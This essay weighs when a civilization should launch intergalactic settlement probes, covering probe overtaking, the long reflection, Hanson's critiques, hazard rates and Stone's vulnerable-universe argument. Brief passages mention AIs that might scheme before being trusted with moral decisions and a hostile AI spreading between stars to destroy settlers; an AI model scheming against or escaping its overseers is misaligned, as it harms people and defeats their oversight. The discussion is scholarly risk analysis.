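A reader of Centauri Dreams made the more basic objection that technology does not improve just because everyone waits for it. Sales of slow computers helped pay for faster ones, and those sales would have collapsed if everyone had held out for next year's model. A civilization waiting for faster probes would have to keep building and testing them. It could avoid settling anything in the meantime by flying test craft that cannot copy themselves.

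For a journey of a billion years, the rule justifies waiting as long as each year of research increases the probes' speed by at least one part in a billion, which in practice means until the technology stops improving. Nobody knows when that will be, but Armstrong and Sandberg thought self-replicating machines were plausible within a few millennia. If probe design matures on a similar timescale, the wait for faster probes might last thousands of years rather than millions. A civilization that wanted to keep debating its values after that would need another reason to delay.

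### Launching probes that later ones can overtake

If a civilization launches a probe at 95% of light speed and another at 99% a million years later, the faster one catches up 24.75 million years after the first launch, about 23.5 million light-years from home. At the average density of galaxies, a sphere of that radius would hold about 60 of the 20 billion galaxies reachable at light speed. The later probe would be the first to reach nearly all but these.

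A government that can already build slow probes could launch them now with the best instructions it has, continue its research and moral debate, and later send faster probes with better instructions. If the debate never ended, or the civilization did not survive to finish it, the slow probes would still arrive.

How long the government has to change its mind depends on the target and the speed of the first probe. This table shows how many years after the original launch a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light could leave and still arrive first. The figures don't account for the expansion of space, which matters only for the most distant target.

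| Target | First probe at 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years | 4 years | 1 year | 2 months |
| A star 1,000 light-years away | 990 years | 240 years | 43 years |
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years | 2.5 million years | 600,000 years | 106,000 years |
| A galaxy a billion light-years away | 990 million years | 240 million years | 43 million years |

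The plan works badly for the nearest stars, where the first probe would arrive before anyone had settled much about their values. It works well for galaxies that slow probes can reach, but it doesn't help with the most distant ones. Probes that hold 50% of light speed can reach only an eighth of the volume that light can, so there would be no slow probe to overtake in the other seven-eighths.

One objection is that a civilization already able to build 99% probes should send those, since with the same instructions they would arrive earlier. The reason to send slower ones is that the instructions might change. Sending a 50% probe to Andromeda instead of a 99% one delays its arrival by about 2.5 million years, in which a star like the Sun burns about 0.025% of its fuel. If there is even a modest chance that later instructions will be much better, the slower launch is worth the delay. Galaxies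 beyond the slow probe's range would be lost altogether, so for those it would be better to wait and send only fast probes.

A slow probe that has been overtaken keeps travelling and may reach a galaxy that the later probe has already settled. If defence is as strong as Wiblin argues, the later probe could hold the galaxy, provided it had enough time to build up. Programming the slow probe to stand down if it finds its target occupied would be more reliable, but that instruction would have to be in the original file and survive the whole journey.

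### Using nearby stars to go faster

Armstrong treats research and settlement as alternatives, but nearby settlements could supply energy, materials and researchers for the next generation of probes. Sandberg models a race to a target 200 light-years away. One group spends 80% of a solar system's resources on an immediate launch at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The other can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. If it first gathers resources from nearby space and uses them all for one launch, it can arrive after 214 years.

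The second group wins only if it gathers for between 7 and about 40 years. Sandberg warns that the strategy may fail if new resources take a long time to develop, and he and Armstrong had earlier estimated that time at about 40 years. A delay that long would take up all the time the second group has in this race, but it would hardly matter on a journey of millions of years.

This is a reason to settle a few nearby stars, but not other galaxies. A settlement ten light-years away could report a discovery 20-odd years after its probe launched, while a discovery in Andromeda could not reach us until at least five million years after launch. The benefit is also limited because dust and radiation eventually cap a probe's speed, however much energy is available. The six-hour design already reaches 99% of light speed using one star's energy.

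Even probes sent to settle nearby stars need instructions at launch. Over such short distances, a later probe would have almost no time to overtake the first, so the government would have to rely on messages instead. These take only 4.3 years to reach Alpha Centauri, but they work only if the settlers obey them.

### Improving probes during the journey

A probe launched early might still become faster during its journey, which would give it both the early start and the extra speed. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* argues that a craft travelling for billions of years would need raw material and manufacturing equipment on board to replace worn-out parts. The same equipment might also build a better engine. A more ambitious proposal is for probes to gather matter on the way, copy themselves in flight and carry whole societies of researchers.

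A probe travelling at 99% of light speed could not pick up much extra mass without slowing down, because bringing a kilogram of stationary gas up to its speed takes about six times as much energy as annihilating that gas would release. Power is also scarce between galaxies. The design in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* cruises on milliwatts and has perhaps 10 watts available for repairs, about half of what a human brain uses.

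It seems more plausible for the home civilization to do the research and transmit the results. If it sent a new design a thousand years after launch, the message would reach a probe travelling at 50% of light speed in year 2,000 and one travelling at 99% in year 100,000, both very early in a billion-year journey. The probe could then stop at a galaxy on its route, build the new engine from local material and continue at the higher speed. This weakens Armstrong's case for waiting, because a probe launched early could still benefit from later research. But the probe would have to settle at least part of that galaxy under whatever instructions it had at the time.

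In-flight improvement also undermines the plan to overtake early probes. If a probe travelling at 50% of light speed stopped, built a launcher and continued at 99%, a 99% probe behind it could no longer catch it. A government that was counting on overtaking its first probes would have to program them before launch not to upgrade themselves.

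## The long reflection: settling values before leaving the solar system

Research on faster probes might end after a few thousand years, but a civilization could still have a reason to stay home, because it might not yet know what the probes should build. Ord and MacAskill propose that it take the time to find out before doing anything irreversible, a period they call the long reflection.

### What Ord and MacAskill propose

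Ord makes the long reflection the second phase of a three-phase strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. This has to come first because a civilization that might well destroy itself within a century cannot plan to spend ten centuries thinking. Humanity then reflects on what it wants, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential.

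Ordinary life would carry on. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages from *The Precipice* in which Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields. Only bold steps that could permanently determine a large part of the future, such as settling other galaxies, would have to wait. Ord would also keep as many options open as possible. He would require a long delay or a large supermajority before choosing any option that closes off others, such as human extinction, the extreme case.

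MacAskill gives more detail about daily politics in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He wants free speech, fairly free migration and a wide variety of political experiments, with international rules to stop any one country from growing populous enough to dominate the rest. He and Ord disagree about whether people may enhance themselves before the reflection. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill counted higher intelligence and greater empathy as improvements according to almost any moral view. Ord is more cautious, and lists genetic improvement of human biology among the steps that people should be confident about before they take them.

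Ord's and MacAskill's estimates of how long the reflection would last range from centuries to a million years. Ord guesses centuries or more, with extra time for a project like settling other galaxies. MacAskill suggested 10,000 years in one interview, with perhaps ten billion people taking part, and a million years in another. Waiting even a million years would put only about 0.02% of the now reachable universe out of reach.

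Ord thinks a project could go ahead without a finished moral theory, once people were sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what they were aiming at. To meet his standard for that confidence, they would need an agreement that people a thousand years later would still accept, rather than a truce that reflects who held power at the time. MacAskill thinks the long reflection might end in a compromise, in which part of civilization pursues art and ordinary flourishing while other parts pursue pure bliss.

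Others would wait until a condition is met rather than for a set period. The philosopher Caleb, in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), would allow no irreversible settlement until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. *The Long (Self-)Correction* sets a harder condition. It argues that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realize how bad, so they would have to fix their own flaws before they could trust their conclusions.

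### The argument from moral error

The case for waiting has five premises:

1. Past societies did terrible things and thought them right.
2. Ours probably does too.
3. Settling space would copy our mistakes to other galaxies, where nobody could easily correct them.
4. Waiting costs very little.
5. Thinking for longer would remove some of the mistakes.

MacAskill supports the first premise with the example of Aristotle, who devoted his life to ethics and still defended slavery because he thought some people needed slaves to live well. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, applies the same thought to space settlement. A civilization that left for space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with it, one that left sixty years ago might have taken segregation, and one that leaves today might take factory farming. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious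 if ours were the first society without a major moral error.

We may not have corrected the worst moral errors yet. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that we judge the past by present values, so history will look like progress whichever way it went. They add that much of the real progress came about because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens cannot do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain, so the process that corrected past errors may miss the ones that remain.

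That answer strengthens the second premise but weakens the fifth. If much of the change came from pressure by the victims, history offers less evidence that calm debate alone can bring it about. Bentham's Bulldog defends the fifth premise by arguing that we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount of thinking already, so anyone who denies that more would help should want less. That doesn't follow, because extra thinking might make little difference either way. But delay loses so little that even a small improvement would justify it.

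### How much a moral mistake could cost

The possible gain from reflection depends on how much value a mistake would lose. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of likely futures achieve most of the possible value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to reach the best ones.

A technical-sounding disagreement in population ethics can have this effect. Totalists value a population by the sum of everyone's welfare, Σwᵢ. Critical-level theorists first subtract a threshold c from each person's welfare, which gives Σ(wᵢ − c). Suppose the same resources could support either 1,000 people with welfare of 1 each or 50 people with welfare of 10 each. A totalist scores the large population at 1,000 and the small one at 500. A critical-level theorist with a threshold of 2 scores the large population at −1,000 and the small one at 400. If probes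 filled the galaxies on the totalist plan and the critical-level view were right, the result would be worse than leaving the galaxies empty.

Even without such reversals, modest errors compound. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a model in which the value of the future is the product of many factors, each between zero and one. If a civilization gets each of ten factors 80% right, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that such a model has no room for futures of negative value, which are easy to imagine. The objection is sound, but it makes moral mistakes look more serious, since a bad enough one could make the total negative.

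MacAskill put the share that humanity will achieve if it survives below 1% in *What We Owe the Future*, later raised it to nearly 10%, and now says 5% to 10%. Suppose reflection would raise the share from 10%, the top of that range, to 11%, a relative gain of one tenth. At Ord's loss rate of one part in five billion a year, the approximate rule Δp/p > r · d implies that this gain would justify about 500 million years of delay, or about 455 million without the approximation.

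A reflection of 10,000 years would have to achieve far less. Raising the share from 10% to 10.00002% would make up for the delay. So would a one-in-50,000 chance of raising it to 11%, provided that the reflection did no harm if it failed to do so.

These sums assume, as Bostrom's did, that value keeps growing with resources. If it doesn't, waiting would gain us much less. A small share need not mean a bleak future. Moorhouse points out in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that our own world, even with all its pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that a great future could.

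### The Deep Reflection

The newest version of the long reflection replaces most of the waiting with AI labour. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people reflected. It argues that, at some point, a few years of AI-assisted work may achieve more than humans could in a thousand, and calls this shorter version a Deep Reflection.

If the reflection took years instead of centuries, a ban on launches would not have to last as long, and the civilization would face the risks of waiting for a shorter time. These advantages matter more than the galaxies saved, which would number only a few thousand out of 20 billion.

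But the plan requires AIs that are good at ethics, and people must be able to tell that they are. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog would give AIs most high-stakes decisions only once people had strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming. The AIs would also have to hold coherent preferences, change their minds for good reasons and prove themselves on low-stakes decisions first. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building benchmarks for the AIs' philosophical ability and asking professional philosophers whether the AIs outdo the best humans.

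Neither test solves the original problem. If humans are prone to grave moral error, philosophers may give high marks to AIs that share their mistakes, and nobody has the correct answers that a benchmark would need. Success at running a company would show good judgement about how to achieve goals, but much less about which goals are worth pursuing.

A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* raised a related worry, that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against the world. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Faster thinking produces longer chains. Comparing many independent chains would catch random errors, but not a bias that all the AIs picked up in training.

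In 2018 MacAskill said that it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while humans kept the judgement or handed it over gradually. This is safer, but it limits how much AI can speed up the reflection, because people might need generations to accept a conclusion that an AI could reach in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare persuading people with explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

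### Hanson's objection about enforcement

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, an October 2021 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He notes that irreversible change is common. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that a society could undo only with enormous effort. Preventing all such change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks such coordination could fairly be called world government.

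The natural reply is to prohibit much less. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion of his post, one commenter suggested allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on cost and coordination, and that if one allows enough of both, perhaps no choice except extinction is irreversible. His answer works for changes in family life or the layout of cities, but it is much less convincing for a probe travelling at 99% of light speed. Even a craft at 99.9% would need about 110 years to catch up for each year of the probe's head start, and the probe might reach its target first. A launch is also a distinct event that inspectors can define and look for, unlike a slow change in customs.

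Another commenter doubted that anyone could hold back a technology that people want for themselves, such as a treatment for ageing, but thought it possible to delay technologies that are expensive and offer individuals nothing. That description fits probes that take millions of years to arrive very well, but less so probes to the nearest stars, because people might hope to profit from those within their lifetimes.

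Ord opposes a single world state, which he fears might turn totalitarian or lock in bad values. He would use only the minimum binding international rules needed to reach existential security, and a ban on launches could be added to them. But a narrow rule may still need intrusive enforcement. A single hidden launch would defeat the ban, so inspectors would need access to every suitable launcher in the solar system for as long as the reflection lasted.

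MichaelA replies that a civilization could not have reached existential security without first learning to stop small groups from causing disasters, so by then it should have decent answers. According to the EA Forum entry, Hanson and the blogger Felix Stocker object that reaching that level of security would take large, irreversible decisions about global governance, human enhancement and perhaps space settlement, which are the questions people were going to reflect on. Ord accepts part of this. He says humanity would have to lock in a little, above all a commitment to avoid catastrophe, to leave the rest open, and he suggests writing it like a constitution that is very hard to amend.

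The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, raises the separate objection that a world controlled by careful, modest and altruistic thinkers has already escaped most of the bad futures. The long reflection would then be available mainly to the civilizations that need it least, and it would not help a civilization where events run out of control before it can begin.

### Hanson's objection about never stopping

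Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. People would grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so, possibly forever.

The original poster replied that an endless reflection would still be better than human extinction or a future in which economic pressure strips away everything people value, and noted that most of human history was static by modern standards. Hanson disagreed. He prefers an unconstrained "Age of Em", a competitive economy of emulated human brains that he described in an earlier book, to an eternal reflection. He also doubts that the limits people would impose after reflecting would make the future better. Much of this dispute is about values, because his critics wanted a future that is good by present standards and Hanson is content with one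 that departs a long way from them.

If a reflection would raise the achieved share from 10% to 11%, but an endless one would achieve almost nothing, it is worth starting only if the chance that it never ends is below about 9%. The galaxies lost by waiting hardly affect this result, and the rule for ending the reflection matters far more. A commenter on Overcoming Bias proposed that a two-thirds vote of humanity should unlock dangerous technologies. A lower threshold would make it harder for a minority to block expansion, but easier for a temporary majority to launch too soon.

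### Whether debate alone improves values

Hanson quotes Stocker's doubt that people could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum". Larks (2022) develops this worry in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, arguing that war, trade and scarcity punish groups that misunderstand the world. Without these pressures, he expects ideas to spread because they are fun to believe or because they stigmatize doubters. He thinks universities, for example, have absorbed bad ideas more readily than businesses, which lose money when they are wrong. If growth stopped as well, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments against one another.

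A comment on the blog argues that a static society might be the wrong judge of an expanding one, because its values would suit a static society. The comment compares this to a fish debating whether to leave the sea, which will conclude that it should stay because its body suits the water.

MacAskill answers that the reflection would include experiments as well as discussion. Different societies would try different ways of living, and migration would show which ones people preferred. Larks sees two problems with this test. A pleasant society might survive only by drawing on others, for instance by having no children and taking in people born elsewhere. And MacAskill's proposed limits on national population could close the most attractive countries to newcomers, so migration would no longer show which societies people preferred.

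Larks admits to attacking a harsh reading of the long reflection, in which the economy stops growing. The objection is much weaker against Ord's version, because Ord expects progress to continue in most fields. But even in that version, no experiment near the Sun could show how settlers' values would change over a million years of isolation. Larks would prefer to reflect and expand at the same time, which could provide that evidence, but only after some launches.

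A long debate might also make good values worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether moral progress might be a random walk in which we have been lucky so far, so that another thousand years would carry us back towards the average. MacAskill said that it isn't random in general, because good arguments pull people towards better views, but he called this a weak force. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to the 2022 book on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson goes further and doubts that expert deliberation has ever been a large force in changing values.

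Neither side has measured the pull. If it is weak but real, a longer reflection gives it more time to work, provided that something restrains the stronger forces of fashion, self-interest and propaganda throughout.

### Who would be in charge

Whoever restrained those forces would have great influence over the result. In his 2022 reply, Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to promote reflection and limit competition might itself lock in values, and complains that MacAskill does not consider this risk. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) accuses MacAskill and his movement of making themselves humanity's legislators without asking for its consent, and adds that most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting lock-in came from conquest. Another commenter on Hanson's blog found it funny that two moral philosophers would prescribe several millennia of moral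 philosophy.

MacAskill anticipated the joke in 2018, conceding that the conclusion might seem self-serving from a philosopher. He replies that nobody should commit the world to one moral theory or method, and that the debate should involve everyone. He imagines how this might work in What We Owe the Future's *Afterwards*, a short story. Before its Reflection begins, humanity sets aside every galaxy with at least a 1% chance of developing advanced life, about a third of the 20 billion total. It then divides the rest equally among Earth's twelve billion people, so everyone gets slightly more than one.

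Dividing the galaxies equally would protect people from an elite better than a promise to consult them, since nobody could decide what happens to another person's galaxy without buying it. But someone has to choose the equal division before the reflection starts, and enforce it afterwards. The rule also leaves out anyone born or created later, including digital minds.

### Whether people would come to agree

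MacAskill once hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct view, if there is one. He and Moorhouse now think it is unlikely, even in favourable conditions, that most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and also want to act on it.

People agree about a great deal, such as the value of health and wealth, but this agreement may end once everyone has plenty, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied would both cure diseases today. With enough technology, the hedonist might create undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, and the other would see little point in that.

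Social pressure also makes people's values look more alike than they are. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little reflecting so far, and their values could move further apart as they do more. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. Two walkers who start together are still close after ten metres in any direction, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in heading will have put them far apart.

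If there are moral facts, people might discover them and still not act on them. The correct view could strike most people as alien. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning truths that would demand large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth without changing their behavior, just as many people think they should give more to charity but don't.

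If there are no moral facts, there is even less reason to expect agreement. Two people could both become utilitarians and still differ about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. They could also differ about how to reflect, such as how much weight to give their first intuitions. Removing factual mistakes and contradictions would not settle these questions.

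An anti-realist can still have a reason to wait. Bentham's Bulldog compares ethics with beauty and argues that someone who wants a beautiful universe should plan it carefully, even if beauty is subjective. On this account, reflection helps each party find out what it would want if it were better informed, but it doesn't produce one set of instructions that all parties endorse. They would have to bargain over what the probes carry.

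### Doing without a pause

Some people have nothing to wait for. On the simplest anti-realist view, a better future just means one that you prefer now, so your present values cannot be mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would dismiss open-ended moral reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their idealized selves as alien. A citizen who wants galaxies full of people living as their grandparents did may not want to hear what a wiser version of themselves would choose. That citizen knows what to vote for, but the government still has to write a file, and two parties want different things in it.

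MacAskill and Moorhouse think that settlers who pursue their own happiness, without aiming at the good, would bring about a good future only on a few moral views. Such settlers might fill the galaxies with happy people, much as Adam Smith's butcher and baker fed the town by looking after themselves. But self-interest gives them no reason to create good lives that don't benefit them, and it may give them a reason to create miserable servants.

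Trade offers a better chance. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar world, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the utilitarians, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for. The story in *Afterwards* ends similarly, with the parties swapping galaxies after no argument convinces everyone.

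Such deals become harder when several groups each want as many galaxies as they can get. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people who want more however much they have. If they therefore got 1% of the galaxies and nobody gained much from trading, a correct altruistic view would govern about 1% of the future. A group might also extort resources by threatening to create whatever another group most hates, and carrying out even a few of these threats could outweigh a great deal of good.

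Trade could replace the search for agreement, but the parties would have to make their deals before launch, because settlers in most of the galaxies could never get a message home to renegotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to bargain early. People who want only a comfortable life will give up distant galaxies for little in return while they are still poor, but once they are rich and have that life, they may want more galaxies. Negotiating who gets what and writing contracts that the probes can carry might take years or decades rather than 10,000 years.

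## Catastrophe, stagnation and entrenched power during the wait

Suppose a civilization turns down the quick bargain and stays in its solar system for 10,000 years to reflect. At Ord's loss rate, the delay puts about two millionths of the reachable universe out of range. The civilization also has to survive the wait, keep the ability to launch, and stay free enough for its reflection to be worthwhile.

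### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, h, is the probability in any one year that a catastrophe destroys a waiting civilization or permanently cripples it. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for d years is e^(−hd). If h is one in a million, the chance of one occurring within 10,000 years is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. That is 5,000 times the share of resources that the delay puts out of reach.

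The earlier break-even rule left this risk out. Let p be the share of the possible value that the future would achieve after a launch in year t, and p′ its increase per year. In expectation, that launch is worth p · e^(−(r + h)t), which rises only while

p′/p > r + h

Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while values improve at a proportional rate greater than r plus h. Counting only the lost galaxies, a 10,000-year reflection had to raise the share from 10% to 10.00002%. With a hazard of one in a million a year, the share has to reach 10.1%. An improvement from 10% to 11% justifies about 95,000 years of waiting with this hazard, compared with hundreds of millions without it.

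The rule compares one year with the next. A civilization that expects to learn nothing for 9,000 years and a great deal in the thousand after that should weigh the gain from the whole wait against its risk.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of catastrophe in 10,000 years | What a 10% share must become to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 10.0001% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10.1% |
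| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 27% |
| 1 in 550 | almost 100% | no share is high enough |

An annual risk of one in a million is optimistic. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of natural disasters alone wiping out humanity is below one in 870,000 a year. A total risk of one in a million therefore assumes that the civilization has almost eliminated the dangers it creates. The last row of the table corresponds to Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. If that risk continued, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million.

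### Settlement as insurance

The 1% overstates the price of waiting if a launch would have left some of the danger in place. A civilization that launches today also has to live through the next 10,000 years. If h₀ is the hazard for a civilization that stays home and h₁ the hazard over the same years for one that launches, waiting is worthwhile while

p′/p > r + h₀ − h₁

This assumes that most of the future's value lies well beyond those 10,000 years. If launching did not change the hazard, the risk would not affect the comparison, leaving only the two parts in a million.

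Some dangers, such as a war, an engineered disease or a failed state, are local. They could ruin one solar system without harming a self-sufficient settlement around another star. Others, such as a hostile AI that transmits copies of itself or self-replicating weapons, could spread between stars. An early launch avoids at most the local part of the 1% risk, which is 0.9 percentage points if nine-tenths of the risk is local and 0.1 points if only a tenth is. In the second case, reflection breaks even if it raises the 10% share to 10.01%.

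In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) sets out the argument for settling space as insurance against extinction. A catastrophe can end humanity only if it strikes every population. Settling space would make that much less likely by creating independent populations, so that disaster in one would not necessarily bring disaster to the others. Christopher Lankhof also favours settlement. He argues in *Security Among The Stars* that it can significantly increase security at a manageable cost if people do it right.

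If every danger were local, very little settlement would be enough. Suppose each system has a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year, or about one in 10,000 per century. If the civilization settled one other star, and each system could repopulate the other within a century, humanity would end only if both failed in the same century. The chance of that is about one in 100 million in any given century. Over 10,000 years, the second settlement would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to one in a million, which is less than the loss from receding galaxies.

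This argument supports settling a star or two, but it gives no reason to hurry to other galaxies. Gottlieb adds that a civilization could delay even those first settlements until it was wiser or had cheaper technology, unless it had reason to think it was passing through an especially dangerous period.

### Thorstad and the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settlement would bring safety soon. He is sceptical of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity faces high risk for a short while and very low risk ever after. If the risk of extinction always stayed at one in a million a year, with or without settlements, a civilization would last a million years on average. It would have about an 8% chance of surviving the 2.5 million years that a probe needs to reach Andromeda, and would almost certainly die out before it could reach most of the 20 billion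 galaxies, whenever it launched.

Thorstad grants that settlement protects against natural disasters, since an asteroid is unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But people who think existential risk is high mostly blame technology. Ord puts natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of his one-in-six estimate for total existential risk. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that controls all life on Earth but cannot overcome a few colonists on Mars. He accepts that distances of many light-years could give settlers time to prepare, but expects that settling so far away would take many millennia.

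His point about timing matters less for a civilization that already has working probes. It could have a foothold at Alpha Centauri within five years and, based on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, an industrial base there about 40 years later. His point about the source of the danger still applies, because a technology that could kill everyone in one system might also reach the next.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies that some settlements would escape even dangers that spread. Interstellar distances would make war difficult and mostly pointless. A malicious AI or a ruinous ideology can travel at the speed of light, but someone has to receive it, and some settlers would have left home to avoid contact. If there were enough settlements, a minority that cut themselves off could make a long future possible.

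A commenter objected that an AI trying to kill everyone would not need a receiver, because sending an automated weapon is much easier than sending a colony. Rendall answered that few attackers would bother to hunt down isolated settlers, and that defenders would see the weapon coming. But the commenter pointed out that an AI with the goal of using all available matter for computing would have a reason to hunt them down. Rendall also admits that no settlement would be completely isolated. His argument shows only that settlement might end the time of perils.

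Even a 1% chance of permanent safety would make the expected future enormous. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall's second reply, suggests that a single benign superintelligence might permanently neutralize the other threats. If it could do so from home, a civilization might reach safety without expanding into space.

### Stone's argument that more colonies mean more danger

Jordan Stone argued in 2025 that interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future. On this view h₁ is higher than h₀, so launching adds to the danger. Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, lists the dangers that worry him most:

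- vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached
- self-replicating spacecraft armed to eliminate any civilization they find
- faster-than-light travel, if it allowed attacks that nobody could detect in advance
- information so harmful and contagious that it topples any society that receives it

He argues that independent civilizations will diverge and any of them could set off such a disaster, by malice or by accident. If each of N systems has a chance s of doing so per century, the chance that none does in T centuries is (1 − s)^(NT). However small s is, this approaches zero as N and T grow.

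Ord, commenting on the argument, observed that 100 billion settled systems would together face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep the total at 1% per century, each system's own risk would have to be below one in ten trillion.

Ord also worked out an example in which settling more planets provides insurance against local disasters but adds sources of disasters that spread. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone, and survivors can resettle lost planets. The risk of losing every planet is about 10% per century with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with six, at about seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk reaches 63%.

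Nobody knows whether these disasters are physically possible. Stone puts the probability that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at anywhere from 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". Even if vacuum decay is physically possible, triggering it might take more energy than any civilization could concentrate.

The argument also depends on there being dangers that settlers cannot defend against. In 2025 Stone thought that attackers would eventually overcome any defence in space. He now expects fundamental physics to favour defenders, which would make armed probes and hostile AIs less threatening. A reader of Rendall's post cited an estimate that lasers are effective only out to about one light-second against targets that can dodge. This leaves disasters such as vacuum decay, which military defences cannot stop.

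The mathematics assumes that the systems act independently and that s does not keep falling. If the risk across the whole galaxy started at 1% per century and halved every century, the total over all time would be about 2%. The risks would also not be independent if 100 billion systems ran the same well-tested AI, although any flaw in that AI would be present in all of them. Stone regards moral convergence as one of the best reasons for reassurance, because civilizations could agree not to risk destroying the universe without agreeing about much else. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that civilizations would converge on the much harder question of what to build.

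Distance would limit the damage from any single disaster. A wave of vacuum decay could not reach us from galaxies too far away to send a message home. But distance would not help if every galaxy eventually set off a disaster of its own.

Stone's case is strongest against filling the Milky Way with powerful civilizations that nobody can coordinate. It is much weaker against settling six stars, or against sending machines that gather energy without putting anyone in a position to run dangerous experiments. Whether a full galaxy would be safer than a single solar system depends on numbers that nobody can estimate. If staying home carried a hazard of one in a million a year, and the chance of a galaxy-ending accident were one in 10^15 per system per year, a hundred billion systems would face a total hazard of one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the hazard at home. At one in 10^18 per system,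 the total would be one in ten million a year, a tenth of the hazard at home.

If Stone is right, the 10,000-year wait makes the civilization safer and gives it time to learn which disasters are possible. That advantage shrinks if aliens exist, since they could trigger the same disasters. Stone thinks their existence might even strengthen the case for rapid expansion.

### Stagnation

A civilization could survive for 10,000 years and still never launch. Its engineers might lose the skills, its industry might decline, or its citizens might come to see leaving as pointless or wrong. A temporary loss of ability would do little harm, even if recovery took a thousand years. For anyone who cares about reaching other galaxies, a permanent loss would be almost as bad as extinction, so h should include the yearly chance of it.

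Recovery could itself be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a shock that returns today's world to the conditions of 1924. The risk of existential catastrophe might fall at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again. If each recovery carried a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, a civilization that had to recover ten times during its wait would have about a 65% chance of suffering one.

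Their basic model explains why standing still can be dangerous even without a collapse. The hazard rate δ depends on the level of technology, A. The chance of surviving for good is e^(−X), where X is the total of the hazard rate over all future time:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The second form adds up the risk at each level of technology. Advancing faster reduces the time spent at each level and so reduces the total risk, X, if that total is finite. If technology stops at a level where any hazard remains, X grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

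Suppose a civilization has to pass through a dangerous stage before it reaches safety, and each year of that stage carries a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If the stage lasts a thousand years, the total risk is about 10%. Moving through it twice as fast reduces the risk to about 5%, while pausing for 10,000 years partway through raises it to more than 63%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why later stages might be safer. In their second model, a society's consumption is C = A·x, where x is the share of its potential consumption that it chooses to keep. The rest goes on safety. The hazard rate is

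δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

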